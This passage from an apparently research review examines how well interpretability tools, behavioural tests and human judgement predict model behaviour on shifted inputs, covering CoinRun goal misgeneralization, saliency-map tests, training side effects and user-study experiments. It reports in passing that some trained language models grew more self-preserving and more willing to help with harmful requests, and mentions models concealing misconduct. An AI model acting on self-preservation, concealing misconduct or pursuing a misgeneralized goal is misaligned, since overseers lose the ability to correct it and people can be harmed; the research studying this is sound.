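The results are evidence against the general claim that only causal features predict reliably. Li and colleagues found that the different types of hierarchical head were about equally associated with the nesting rule, even though ablation suggested that one type supports the rule and the other interferes with it. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison, but few networks had violation-detecting heads. Huang and colleagues' own results include an exception. When they reworded the name task, a classifier that read activity outside the causal variables scored 0.749, compared with 0.665 for one that read the causal variables. But reading the causal variables worked better on most other shifts.

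The causal-variable check also assumes that an answer reached by the familiar mechanism is probably correct, which fails for the bracket strings. A network with the equal-count rule would compare the totals of `())(` as usual and accept it. If the intended rule was the nesting rule, this answer would be wrong but would probably pass the check, because the network's mechanism worked normally. The hierarchical heads address this problem because they are used to forecast which rule a network learned.

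*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it applies the check to a model that judges whether computer programs are correct. Swapping the model's internal activity between programs can show that a certain direction in that activity controls the model's verdict, but not that the verdict is right.

Causal knowledge has a clearer advantage for repairing a model. A developer who wanted bracket networks to follow the nesting rule might try strengthening their sign-matching heads because these heads are associated with that rule. The ablation results suggest that this could easily make the networks worse.

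### Ranking models for new data

Developers often have several models with similar accuracy and want to know which will do best on a new kind of data. In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023) tried to rank models using only ten examples of the new data. They used attributions from methods such as LIME and SHAP, which score how much each word influenced the output.

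One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to answer yes whenever the second sentence appears word for word inside the first. This fails for "The manager knew the athlete mentioned the actor", which doesn't imply "The manager knew the athlete". If the repeated words have high attributions, the model may be relying on the shortcut. In this example, the repeated words' attributions totaled 0.31, 0.253 and −0.04 in three models, and the models with lower totals were more accurate on the new data. Only the third model answered this example correctly, so checking the answers would not have distinguished the other two.

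Singhal and colleagues designed a score of this kind for each task and measured how often it put a pair of models in the right order. They compared it with simply counting correct answers on the same ten examples. These are the results for models that differed mainly in how much of the new data they had seen in extra training:

| Ranking method | Swapped words | Repeated words | Repeated clauses |
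|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on ten examples | 88.7% | 90.6% | 81.6% |
| Best task-specific attribution score | 91.4% | 91.3% | 87.1% |
| Model's confidence | 9.2% | 40.4% | 52.8% |

The attributions helped, but usually not by much, and only when the researchers already knew which shortcut to look for. Most of the general-purpose scores did clearly worse than counting correct answers. A developer would also have to choose a score without knowing which would work best.

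The method was less dependable for models with different designs. On the swapped-words task, one score ranked two pairs of models correctly almost every time and two other pairs incorrectly every time. The score consistently differed between the models in a pair, but the difference didn't always correspond to accuracy. Counting correct answers was also much less reliable for these models, at 61 percent, so a developer can't be very confident in either method.

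The Circuit Alignment Score, which Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, introduced in September 2026, requires no examples of the new data. It applies to image classifiers. For each class, such as dogs, a program extracts the circuit that the network uses on photographs and the one it uses on another kind of image, such as paintings. Sᵢⱼ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the photograph circuit for class i and the painting circuit for class j. With c classes, the score is

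(1/c) Σ Sᵢᵢ − [1 / (c(c − 1))] Σ Sᵢⱼ, where the second sum covers i ≠ j.

Suppose there are only two classes, dogs and horses. If the two dog circuits have a similarity of 0.8, the two horse circuits 0.7, and the mixed pairs 0.2 and 0.3, the score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A network scores highly if it recognises dogs the same way in photographs and paintings, and differently from horses.

Banerjee and colleagues tested 48 classifiers on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained the classifiers on three of these kinds of image and measured accuracy on the fourth. The score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the fourth kind, compared with 0.73 for accuracy on held-out images of the three training kinds. On two larger collections, the score's correlations were 0.82 and 0.79. They compared the score with more than twenty other predictors, but not with a forecast based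 on the training settings, which did best on randomly chosen bracket networks.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the chance of ranking two networks in the wrong order shrinks as the number of sampled image types grows. The correct order here is the one the score would give if averaged over all image types. They assume that this averaged score ranks networks in the same order as accuracy does, and support the assumption with experiments instead of a proof. In practice, they had only three to five familiar types to compare.

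A developer can use the score to choose between classifiers, and the separate similarities to see which classes a classifier may confuse. But the score doesn't show what rule the classifier follows. If every familiar type of image contains the same shortcut, a network could score highly by using it in the same way each time.

### Predicting language models in ordinary use

Li and colleagues could compare hundreds of networks because the networks were small and took little compute to train. People who use a large language model usually have just one, and nobody has a complete list of the rules it might follow. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools for reading a model's internal activity help predict its behaviour under these conditions.

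An AI agent searched the model's responses for surprising behaviour, such as a coding mistake that might come from misleading parameter names. It then edited the prompt, such as by renaming the parameters, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. A second agent, the simulator, predicted whether each edit would change the behaviour. Some simulators saw only the original prompt and response, while others could also use one of three tools that translate the model's internal activity into text or a list of features.

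None of the tools improved the predictions overall, with either target model or with simulators from any of the three model families. The tools helped in some cases, including the one with the parameter names, but in others they missed the relevant information or misled the simulator. They usually described the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the simulator could already see, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

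Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of these behaviours were simple, and that the tools may be more useful for complex ones, such as concealing misconduct. They add that anyone who can run the model could find the right answer by trying the edited prompt.

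## The view that a model should be tested on shifted inputs

Anyone who can run a model can test how it handles an unusual input. A developer who wants to know which bracket rule a network follows can enter `())(` and look at the answer, without fitting a surrogate or examining attention. Supporters of testing think trust in a model should depend mainly on tests like this one, on inputs unlike its training data.

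### The argument that testing is enough

Shen treats an AI system as a tool that turns inputs into outputs. If we count any random numbers it uses as part of the input, it always gives the same output for the same input. A tool has no intentions to judge, so trusting it can only mean expecting it to behave in a certain way. Shen calls the expected behaviour a contract. It specifies the inputs the model will receive, the tasks on which people will measure it and the results that count as success. For the breast cancer network, a contract might require a score of at least 0.9 on patches from any Dutch hospital. The model's trustworthiness is then

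P(the model fulfils the contract | B),

where B is the available evidence about its behaviour.

Shen argues from these definitions that being able to run a model at will is enough to decide whether to trust it. A contract concerns only outputs, and someone who can run the model on any input can measure them without seeing how the model works. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines in this way, and heart patients gradually learn to trust a new pacemaker by checking their pulse.

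Shen also argues that running the model is necessary, at least when it is complex. People can trust a very simple program after reading it, but programmers test longer programs even when they can read every line, and medical researchers run trials of drugs that should work in theory. These comparisons are more convincing than Shen's appeal to theorems in logic about questions that nobody can answer without running the program. Such programs may never stop, so running one may not answer the question either, whereas a network with a fixed number of layers always stops.

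The claim that running a model is sufficient assumes that people have the right inputs and know the right answers. If developers can draw test inputs at random from the source described in the contract, and the model passes all n tests, they can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.1 percent after 3,000 passes. Often they can't get such inputs before the model is in use, so they have to test it on substitutes and reason about the difference. Shen calls this inference and considers it weaker evidence. Knowing the right answers can be just as hard, as in the pneumonia case, where the hospital records were misleading about asthma.

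Shen accepts that interpretation can help in these situations by revealing a likely failure with little or no new data, and before anyone has defined the contract precisely. For example, researchers found that an image classifier used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, so they could expect it to fail on sauce without a spoon. Shen thinks interpretation is much less useful for showing that a model will work, because even dozens of reassuring findings about what it has learned are no substitute for testing it. On this account, interpretation is mainly useful for suggesting what to test.

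### Whether models predict outside their training data

In a November 2026 paper, Pizzochero and Ratti give a reason to prefer shifted inputs to ordinary held-out data. They start from philosophers' distinction between prediction and accommodation. A theory accommodates a fact if someone built the theory to fit it, and predicts the fact otherwise. General relativity predicted that the Sun bends starlight. If Einstein had adjusted the theory to produce that result, the result would have been weaker evidence for the theory.

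A network's correct answer on a training image is an accommodation. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that the same is true of a correct answer on a held-out image from the same hospital, which the network has never seen. Training selects a network for patterns rather than for individual images, and the held-out image contains the same patterns, including the first hospital's way of staining slides, so a network that relied on the staining would do just as well on it. An image from the second hospital shares the patterns that indicate cancer but not the staining. A correct answer on that image is partly a prediction, and evidence that the network doesn't depend on one hospital's methods.

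To measure how far an answer is a prediction, they compare the network's internal representations of different images. Each representation is a list of 512 numbers, scaled to length 1. The prediction score is

S = (average distance to the k nearest training images) / √2,

so 0 means that the image coincides with training images and 1 means that it is as far from them as possible. With k = 10, the median score on the second hospital's images was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for incorrect ones. Among the correct answers, the network's confidence fell sharply as the score rose (a rank correlation of −0.85, with k = 100). The network therefore did best on images that it represented as similar to its training data.

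Pizzochero and Ratti also found low scores in a much larger model. ESM-2, a protein model from Meta with 650 million parameters, filled in hidden parts of 300 proteins that entered a database about five years after its training data ended. The median score for its correct answers was 0.17, and none scored above 0.43. They conclude that successful outputs of machine-learning models are mostly accommodations, and that the best confirmation of a model is continued success when the inputs shift.

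The argument for shifted tests is sound, and the score can't replace them. The median score for correct answers was almost the same at both hospitals (0.18 at the first and 0.19 at the second, with k = 1,000), even though the staining differed. The network may have rightly learned to ignore the stain, but a network can also ignore something that matters. For example, one that follows the equal-count rule might represent `())(` much as it represents `(())`. The score for `())(` would then be low even though the network gets it wrong.

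### The agent that ignored the coin

Two experiments on game-playing agents, from 2019 and 2021, show what behavioural tests can reveal. The agents were tiny by current standards, but the reasoning still applies. Both experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. At least three rules fit this training, and different tests separate them:

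| Possible rule | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | End wall the agent can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | gets the coin | goes to the coin | goes to the coin |
| Go to the end wall | gets the coin | goes to the wall | stays at the wall |
| Keep moving right | gets the coin | goes to the wall | passes through |

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but was pursuing the wrong goal. They then made the end wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which eliminates the second rule as well as the first.

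Examining the network was less conclusive. During training, a part of the network called the critic estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect this estimate. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but could not show whether the coin mattered at all. A comparison of 950 screens with and without a coin showed that the coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. Even then, someone who relied on the critic would have got the agent's rule wrong. The estimate was highest just beside the wall, which suggests the rule "go to the end wall", but the agent kept moving right.

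Success rates can hide a failure like this. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels. That score doesn't show that the agent had partly learned the right goal, because a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 percent, and the paper attributes the small difference to the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Low scores are ambiguous too, because an agent may be incompetent in the new setting. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also scored its agents on the wrong goal, and found that they were still capable of pursuing it.

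Once researchers know which rule an agent has learned, they may be able to change it by adding the right training examples. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of Langosco and colleagues' training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In an independent replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins throughout the level.

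### Altered Atari games

A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Only three had further experimental support. Some were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

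Atrey and colleagues turned three interpretations of saliency maps into testable hypotheses about agents that played the Atari games Breakout and Amidar. They used versions of the games in which they could move objects or change the displayed score, instead of blurring or masking parts of the picture.

| Hypothesis from the map | What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent aims at gaps in the bricks | Moved the gap sideways | The gap became less prominent on the map in some positions and more in others |
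| The Amidar agent uses its displayed score as a guide | Fixed, reset, randomised or counted down the score | The agent played worse, but the score stayed about as prominent |
| The Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies | Moved enemies closer or further away | The enemies' prominence barely changed |

The test of the displayed score is the most informative because it measured the agent's behaviour as well as the map. Changing the score on the screen made the agent play worse, so the agent did depend on it, but the map looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly. For gaps and enemies, Atrey and colleagues measured only how the maps changed. Those results show that the maps were poor evidence for the hypotheses, but they do not show that the agents failed to aim at gaps or avoid enemies. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and then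 testing those hypotheses with experiments. Shen gives interpretation a similar role.

### Extrapolating from a few tests

Tests can cover only a small share of possible inputs. There are about a trillion bracket strings of forty characters, and a language model can receive far more varied inputs. People therefore have to extrapolate from the tests, and several rules can still fit every result. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that two agents with identical observed behaviour can make different decisions once the environment changes. An observer can sometimes rule out certain decisions, but only by making assumptions about how the agent's internal model of the world relates to the data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the same ambiguity between goals that lead to the same behaviour throughout training.

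Extrapolation can still work well if behaviour has a simple structure. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then learned to find a second object. Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Training had never rewarded the agents for choosing between objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that

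P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often for 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. An evaluator could therefore test some of the pairs and predict most of the others. But all the choices were between two objects in the same kind of maze, so the result doesn't show that the scores would work in a different game.

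Conclusions about one agent may not apply to another. Brown and Young found that their agents usually relied more on an object's shape than its colour. Langosco and colleagues had earlier trained an agent to find a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched only in colour, 89 percent of the time.

### How people generalise from a language model's answers

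People usually judge what a language model can do by seeing it answer some questions and extrapolating informally. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, point out that a better model can therefore give worse results in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user realises this and asks it 100 arithmetic questions, which it answers correctly. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user assumes it can do all mathematics and asks it 100 questions of each of these three kinds. The second model gets a third of its questions wrong, although it can answer everything the first model can.

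To study such assumptions, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements from people online. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections and covered subjects from chemistry to moral philosophy.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those in later rounds. On 492 new pairs, BERT distinguished these pairs from the rest with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. A forecast based only on whether the first answer was correct scored 0.60. This suggests that how people generalise is fairly predictable. BERT also predicted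 that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46 percent) than after a right one (32 percent).

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's likely expectations with the actual performance of eight language models. If b is the estimated chance of a correct answer, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, an expectation earns

y b + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

A larger α puts more weight on the questions that the model gets wrong. Each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when at least α/(1 + α) sure that it is right, so α = 1 means 50 percent and α = 99 means 99 percent. The table gives the results for four of the models, scaled so that 1 is perfect:

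| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best for users who need to be only 50 percent sure and worst for those who need to be 99 percent sure. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about larger models, which matters most where mistakes have serious consequences.

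The evidence for this reversal is thin. GPT-4 was still ahead at 90 percent, and at 99 percent it was only 0.013 behind Alpaca. The scores came from 500 sampled pairs of questions and used BERT's estimates of people's expectations, not new human judgements. People's overconfidence in all the models is more striking. At 99 percent, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, so scores of 0.38 or 0.39 mean that people would give each model around a 60 percent chance of answering those questions correctly.

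All eight models are now old, and Vafa and colleagues expect assumptions about models to change as people gain experience. Each participant saw only one answer before revising an estimate, whereas regular users see many. Participants also estimated whether the model's answer would be right, not what the answer would be, so the study didn't test forward simulation.

### Forecasting the side effects of training

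Developers have to extrapolate again whenever they train a model further, because training that targets one trait can change others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, published in October 2026, measured these side effects for 24 traits, such as cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking. They used three language models: Qwen3.5-9B, the version of it before its final training as an assistant, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They increased one trait at a time, for instance by training a model on 50 example answers that displayed it. Another language model then rated the trained model's answers to at least 100 test questions for every trait. The side effect of training trait A on trait B is

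S(A → B) = (score for B after training A) − (score for B before).

Surprisingly, training on cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations on the study's scale, and training a model to say it was sentient increased its tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10.

Hunter and colleagues tried several ways to forecast the side effects of training on example answers. This table shows how well the forecasts correlated with the measured effects:

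| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model to display trait A, without training | 0.58 |
| Average effect on trait B of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with the best instructions | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | about 0.24 |

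The three best forecasts all came from measuring behaviour. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, could read the definitions of the traits, the test questions and the rating instructions, but it saw no results. Hunter and colleagues tried giving Claude ten sets of instructions, including specific theories of how training generalises, and none was clearly better than asking for its intuition. Results from similar models therefore predicted side effects much better than reasoning from a description of the experiment did.

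But the comparison was unequal, because Claude made one set of forecasts for all three models and knew nothing about how any of them responded to training. Many traits moved in a typical direction whatever the training targeted. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, tended to drift back towards its earlier version. The average effect of other training therefore predicted changes well, even though it ignores which trait the new training targets. Claude might have done much better if it had seen some of these results. The other two models had also learned from the same example answers, so part of the 0.71 may reflect quirks of those examples. Even this forecast left about half of the variation in the rankings unexplained, which supports Hunter and colleagues' advice to repeat safety tests after any further training.

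The study doesn't show how well people can forecast side effects, because no people made forecasts. Claude also made the forecast from human personality, by applying published correlations between people's traits to the models. The figure of 0.32 therefore measures how closely the models resemble people, not how well people judge models. Human experts given the same descriptions might do better or worse than Claude. If they could also see the other two models' results, they could match the best forecast by copying those results, without understanding why training one trait changes another.

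## Whether people shown a rule can use it on unusual inputs

The case for readable rules, and much of the case for explanations, depends on how people use a rule once they have it. A doctor who has seen a pneumonia model's graph for asthma must still remember it when an asthmatic patient arrives, work out what the model will predict and realise that the predicted risk is too low. Experiments show that people can succeed at one of these steps and fail at another.

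### Three separate abilities

An evaluator who knows that a network follows the equal-count rule can predict that it will accept `())(`. To recognise this as an error, the evaluator must also know that the intended rule is the nesting rule. People rarely check every output this carefully, so it also matters whether they notice that the string is unusual.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, set out part of this distinction formally. For an input x, f(x) is the right answer, g(x) is the model's output, and the model's error is

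z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise.

In a review of 32 studies of people, every measure of understanding could be classified as a test of f, g or z. Forward and counterfactual simulation test what people know about g. Studies that show people the model's output and ask for their own decision test what they know about f and z together. Noticing that an input is unusual is a different ability, because it tells people when to stop and work out f(x) and g(x) but doesn't reveal either one.

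### Apartments with too many bathrooms

The clearest evidence that people can have one of these abilities without the other comes from four experiments on apartment prices in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 3,800 people online and preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

In the first experiment, 998 people estimated prices in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear model. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and people either saw the numbers it multiplied them by or saw only its prediction. The small model was

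price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The researchers built the two models so that their rounded predictions matched on nearly every apartment. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the model looked. Another 252 people made their estimates without a model.

After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, which had sold for about $650,000. The small model priced it at $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The small model priced it at about $1.52 million, compared with $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom.

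On the ten ordinary apartments, people who could see the small model predicted its output most accurately. Judging by the reported test statistics, their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than in the other three groups. People who could see the eight-feature model did worst, even though they had everything they needed to calculate its output. Lage and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy with decision sets of up to ten lines, perhaps because looking up conditions is easier than adding eight weighted numbers.

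But people who could see the model were worse at correcting its $1.52 million price for the invented apartment. Their own estimates stayed closer to that price than those of people who saw only the prediction. Nobody knows what this apartment would sell for, but $700,000 for two extra bathrooms is clearly too much. For the real apartment, seeing the model made no significant difference to how far people departed from its price, although a later analysis found that people who saw the model's numbers made less accurate estimates.

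People moved their estimates towards a model's predictions, whether the model was visible or hidden. For ordinary apartments, people with a model estimated prices more accurately than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions. For the real apartment with two bathrooms, people without a model came closest to the true price.

People who couldn't see the model's numbers guessed that it would give the invented apartment a lower price than it did, apparently because they assumed it would take the odd layout into account. Someone who scored them only on forward simulation, or how well they predicted the model's output, would conclude that they understood less, although they judged the apartment's value more reliably and were better at correcting the model's error.

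### What removed the effect

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused people, and got similar results. They then changed the procedure in two further experiments to find out why seeing the model made people less likely to correct it.

In the third experiment, people estimated all twelve prices before they knew a model existed. They then saw the model and revised their estimates. This time, people who could see the model corrected it as much as everyone else, possibly because they had already looked carefully at each apartment without a display of numbers to distract them.

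Another possibility is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the earlier experiments, people gave their final estimate while looking at their guess of the model's prediction, which was high for those who understood the model. In the third experiment, people were looking at their own first estimate instead.

The fourth experiment separated these explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues removed that anchor by no longer asking people to guess the model's prediction. They also showed half of the participants a message in red, which said that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take this into account. Everyone used the two-feature model. The two invented apartments were the one from before and a smaller, 350-square-foot one that also had three bathrooms.

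The table shows the approximate effect of seeing the model's numbers in each experiment, calculated from the reported test statistics. A higher figure means that people who saw the numbers corrected the model less than people who did not.

| Conditions | Apartment | Shortfall in correction (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 726 square feet | 0.19 |
| Prices divided by ten | 726 square feet | 0.34 |
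| Own estimate before seeing the model | 726 square feet | 0.01 |
| No anchor, no warning | 726 square feet | 0.37 |
| No anchor, no warning | 350 square feet | 0.35 |
| No anchor, warning | 726 square feet | 0.00 |
| No anchor, warning | 350 square feet | 0.16 (not significant) |

The gap persisted without the anchor, so anchoring can't fully explain it. The warning closed the gap for one apartment and at least narrowed it for the other. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that seeing a model's details overloads people with information, so they fail to notice odd inputs.

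This explanation fits the results, but "overload" may be too strong. The visible model in the fourth experiment had only two features, so people had three numbers to absorb. Seeing a rule they could follow may instead have made the price look justified. The warning doesn't rule this out, because it both pointed out the odd layout and asked people to take it into account, and it could have worked by making them doubt the model. None of the experiments directly measured what people had noticed.

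Some evidence suggests that people who see a rule start to use it in their own judgments. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who could see the small model soon gave first estimates close to the predictions they were about to see. They had probably learned the model's figure of $350,000 for a bathroom and begun to use it themselves. People who do this become better at predicting the model but lose an independent view of the right answer.

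The experiments suggest warning people about unusual inputs and asking for their own judgement before they see the model. A warning requires a way to detect unusual inputs, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose using a second model. This detector would have to check relevant features even if the price model ignores them. For example, the small price model ignores bedrooms, so a detector that examined only bathrooms and floor area could miss a mismatch between bathrooms and bedrooms.

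Being able to read a model can also help people find its weak points. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose apartments with too many bathrooms because they had seen from the model's numbers that it would overprice them. They say this would have been harder with an opaque model. However, reading the model hindered people who were trying to price one apartment after another.

### Which explanations help people predict a model

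The apartment model was simple enough to show in full, but for an opaque model, people have to rely on explanations such as LIME's. Hase and Bansal tested whether five kinds of explanation help people predict neural networks' outputs, using the forward and counterfactual tests described at the start of this report. One network judged whether film reviews were positive, and another used tables of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

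The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples of the network's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted its outputs on the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they made their predictions first without and then with explanations of the original outputs.

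Besides LIME, Hase and Bansal tested four kinds of explanation:

- An anchor is a short list of conditions, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the network's output will very probably stay the same.
- A prototype is a similar training example, shown with the features that make it similar.
- A decision-boundary explanation is a series of small edits that ends by reversing the output.
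- A composite explanation combines the other types.

The table shows how many percentage points each method added to people's accuracy. It splits the same responses in two ways, by type of data (reviews or tables) and by which of the two tests they came from.

| | Film reviews | Tables | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
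| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the twenty changes are statistically significant: LIME's on tables and the prototypes' in the counterfactual test. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of about 2 to 20 points for LIME and 1 to 18 for prototypes. With twenty comparisons, we would expect about one to be significant by chance, so both results need replication. The prototype method also replaces the network's last layer, so people in that group were predicting the behavior of a slightly different model.

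The small number of participants makes it easy to miss a real benefit, so the other results don't show that the explanations were useless. The forward test also demanded a lot of participants' memory, because they couldn't look back at the examples while making predictions. Prototypes may have done better in the counterfactual test because people could see the explanation and the altered input side by side.

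Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the network gave its output. The ratings poorly predicted how much the explanations helped. On tables, people gave composite explanations an average of 5.10, the second-highest rating, although these explanations raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for tables. A modest relationship is possible, but a developer who chose the explanations that users found clearest would have little reason to expect those users to make better predictions.

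One altered review shows how an explanation can help people predict the output on a new input. The network rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny moment". LIME had given high scores to "funny" and "moment", which correctly suggested that the output would stay positive. With LIME or prototypes, five of six predictions were right, up from three of six.

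The other review described "a bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the network's output changed to negative. After people had seen explanations, only 7 of their 13 predictions were right. The anchor explanation was that "bittersweet" made a positive output very likely. This could be accurate about the original review and still not help people predict the output once the word was gone, because a condition that is enough to produce an output may not be necessary for it.

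Hase and Bansal accept that many of their altered reviews were unlike real ones, with phrases such as "vibrant with devoid events". They kept these reviews because a network will give some output for such inputs, and people may need to anticipate it. However, they don't report separate results for the unusual inputs. In both tests, people predicted only the network's output, so the results don't show whether people notice errors.

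Such tests take people a lot of time. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* uses the same before-and-after design with both people and simulators, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that simulators can bypass the explanations they receive.

### Young defendants and short biographies

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) compared people's decisions on data like the model's training data with their decisions after a distribution shift, which neither study above did. They used three tasks, with 1,296 people on each. They expected people to handle unfamiliar cases better than a model, and so to contribute more on those cases.

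Liu and colleagues used three prediction tasks. People predicted whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, whether a defendant in the COMPAS dataset would reoffend within two years, and whether the subject of a short biography was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The researchers trained linear models on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the task, and on biographies of at least 281 characters. The unfamiliar cases were younger defendants and shorter biographies.

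This table compares the models with people who had no help from them:

| Task | Familiar: people | Familiar: model | Unfamiliar: people | Unfamiliar: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The other participants studied five or six examples with explanations before deciding. Some then worked alone, while others could also see the model's prediction and its most important features for each case. On familiar cases, every group was less accurate than the model in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, a few groups did slightly better than the model at predicting what defendants would do, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In the profession task, every group was still significantly worse than the model.

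The accuracy gap between people and models shrank on unfamiliar cases in nearly every comparison. But in the two tasks about defendants, it shrank because the models became less accurate, and people without help became less accurate too. Guessing would be right half the time in these tasks, and little accuracy remained above that level.

In the pre-trial task, every group agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones, as did three of the six groups in the reoffending task. This is weak evidence that people notice when a model is unreliable, because the difference in the pre-trial task also appeared among people who had never seen the model or its predictions. Those people could not have noticed that the model was unreliable, and they agreed with it only when they happened to give the same answer.

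People who saw explanations in the pre-trial task also agreed less often with the model's correct predictions for young defendants, so part of the change was a general drop in agreement, whether the predictions were correct or wrong. However, some groups in both tasks agreed with correct predictions more often than with wrong ones on unfamiliar cases, which was generally not true on familiar cases.

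The results for biographies were different. People agreed with the model's wrong predictions about as often for short biographies as for long ones, and in most groups they agreed with its correct predictions more often for short ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people feel confident about long biographies and overrule the model, but rely on it when there is little to read. Seeing the model's predictions made people more accurate in this task, but it also made them agree more often with its mistakes on short biographies, where the model was weaker.

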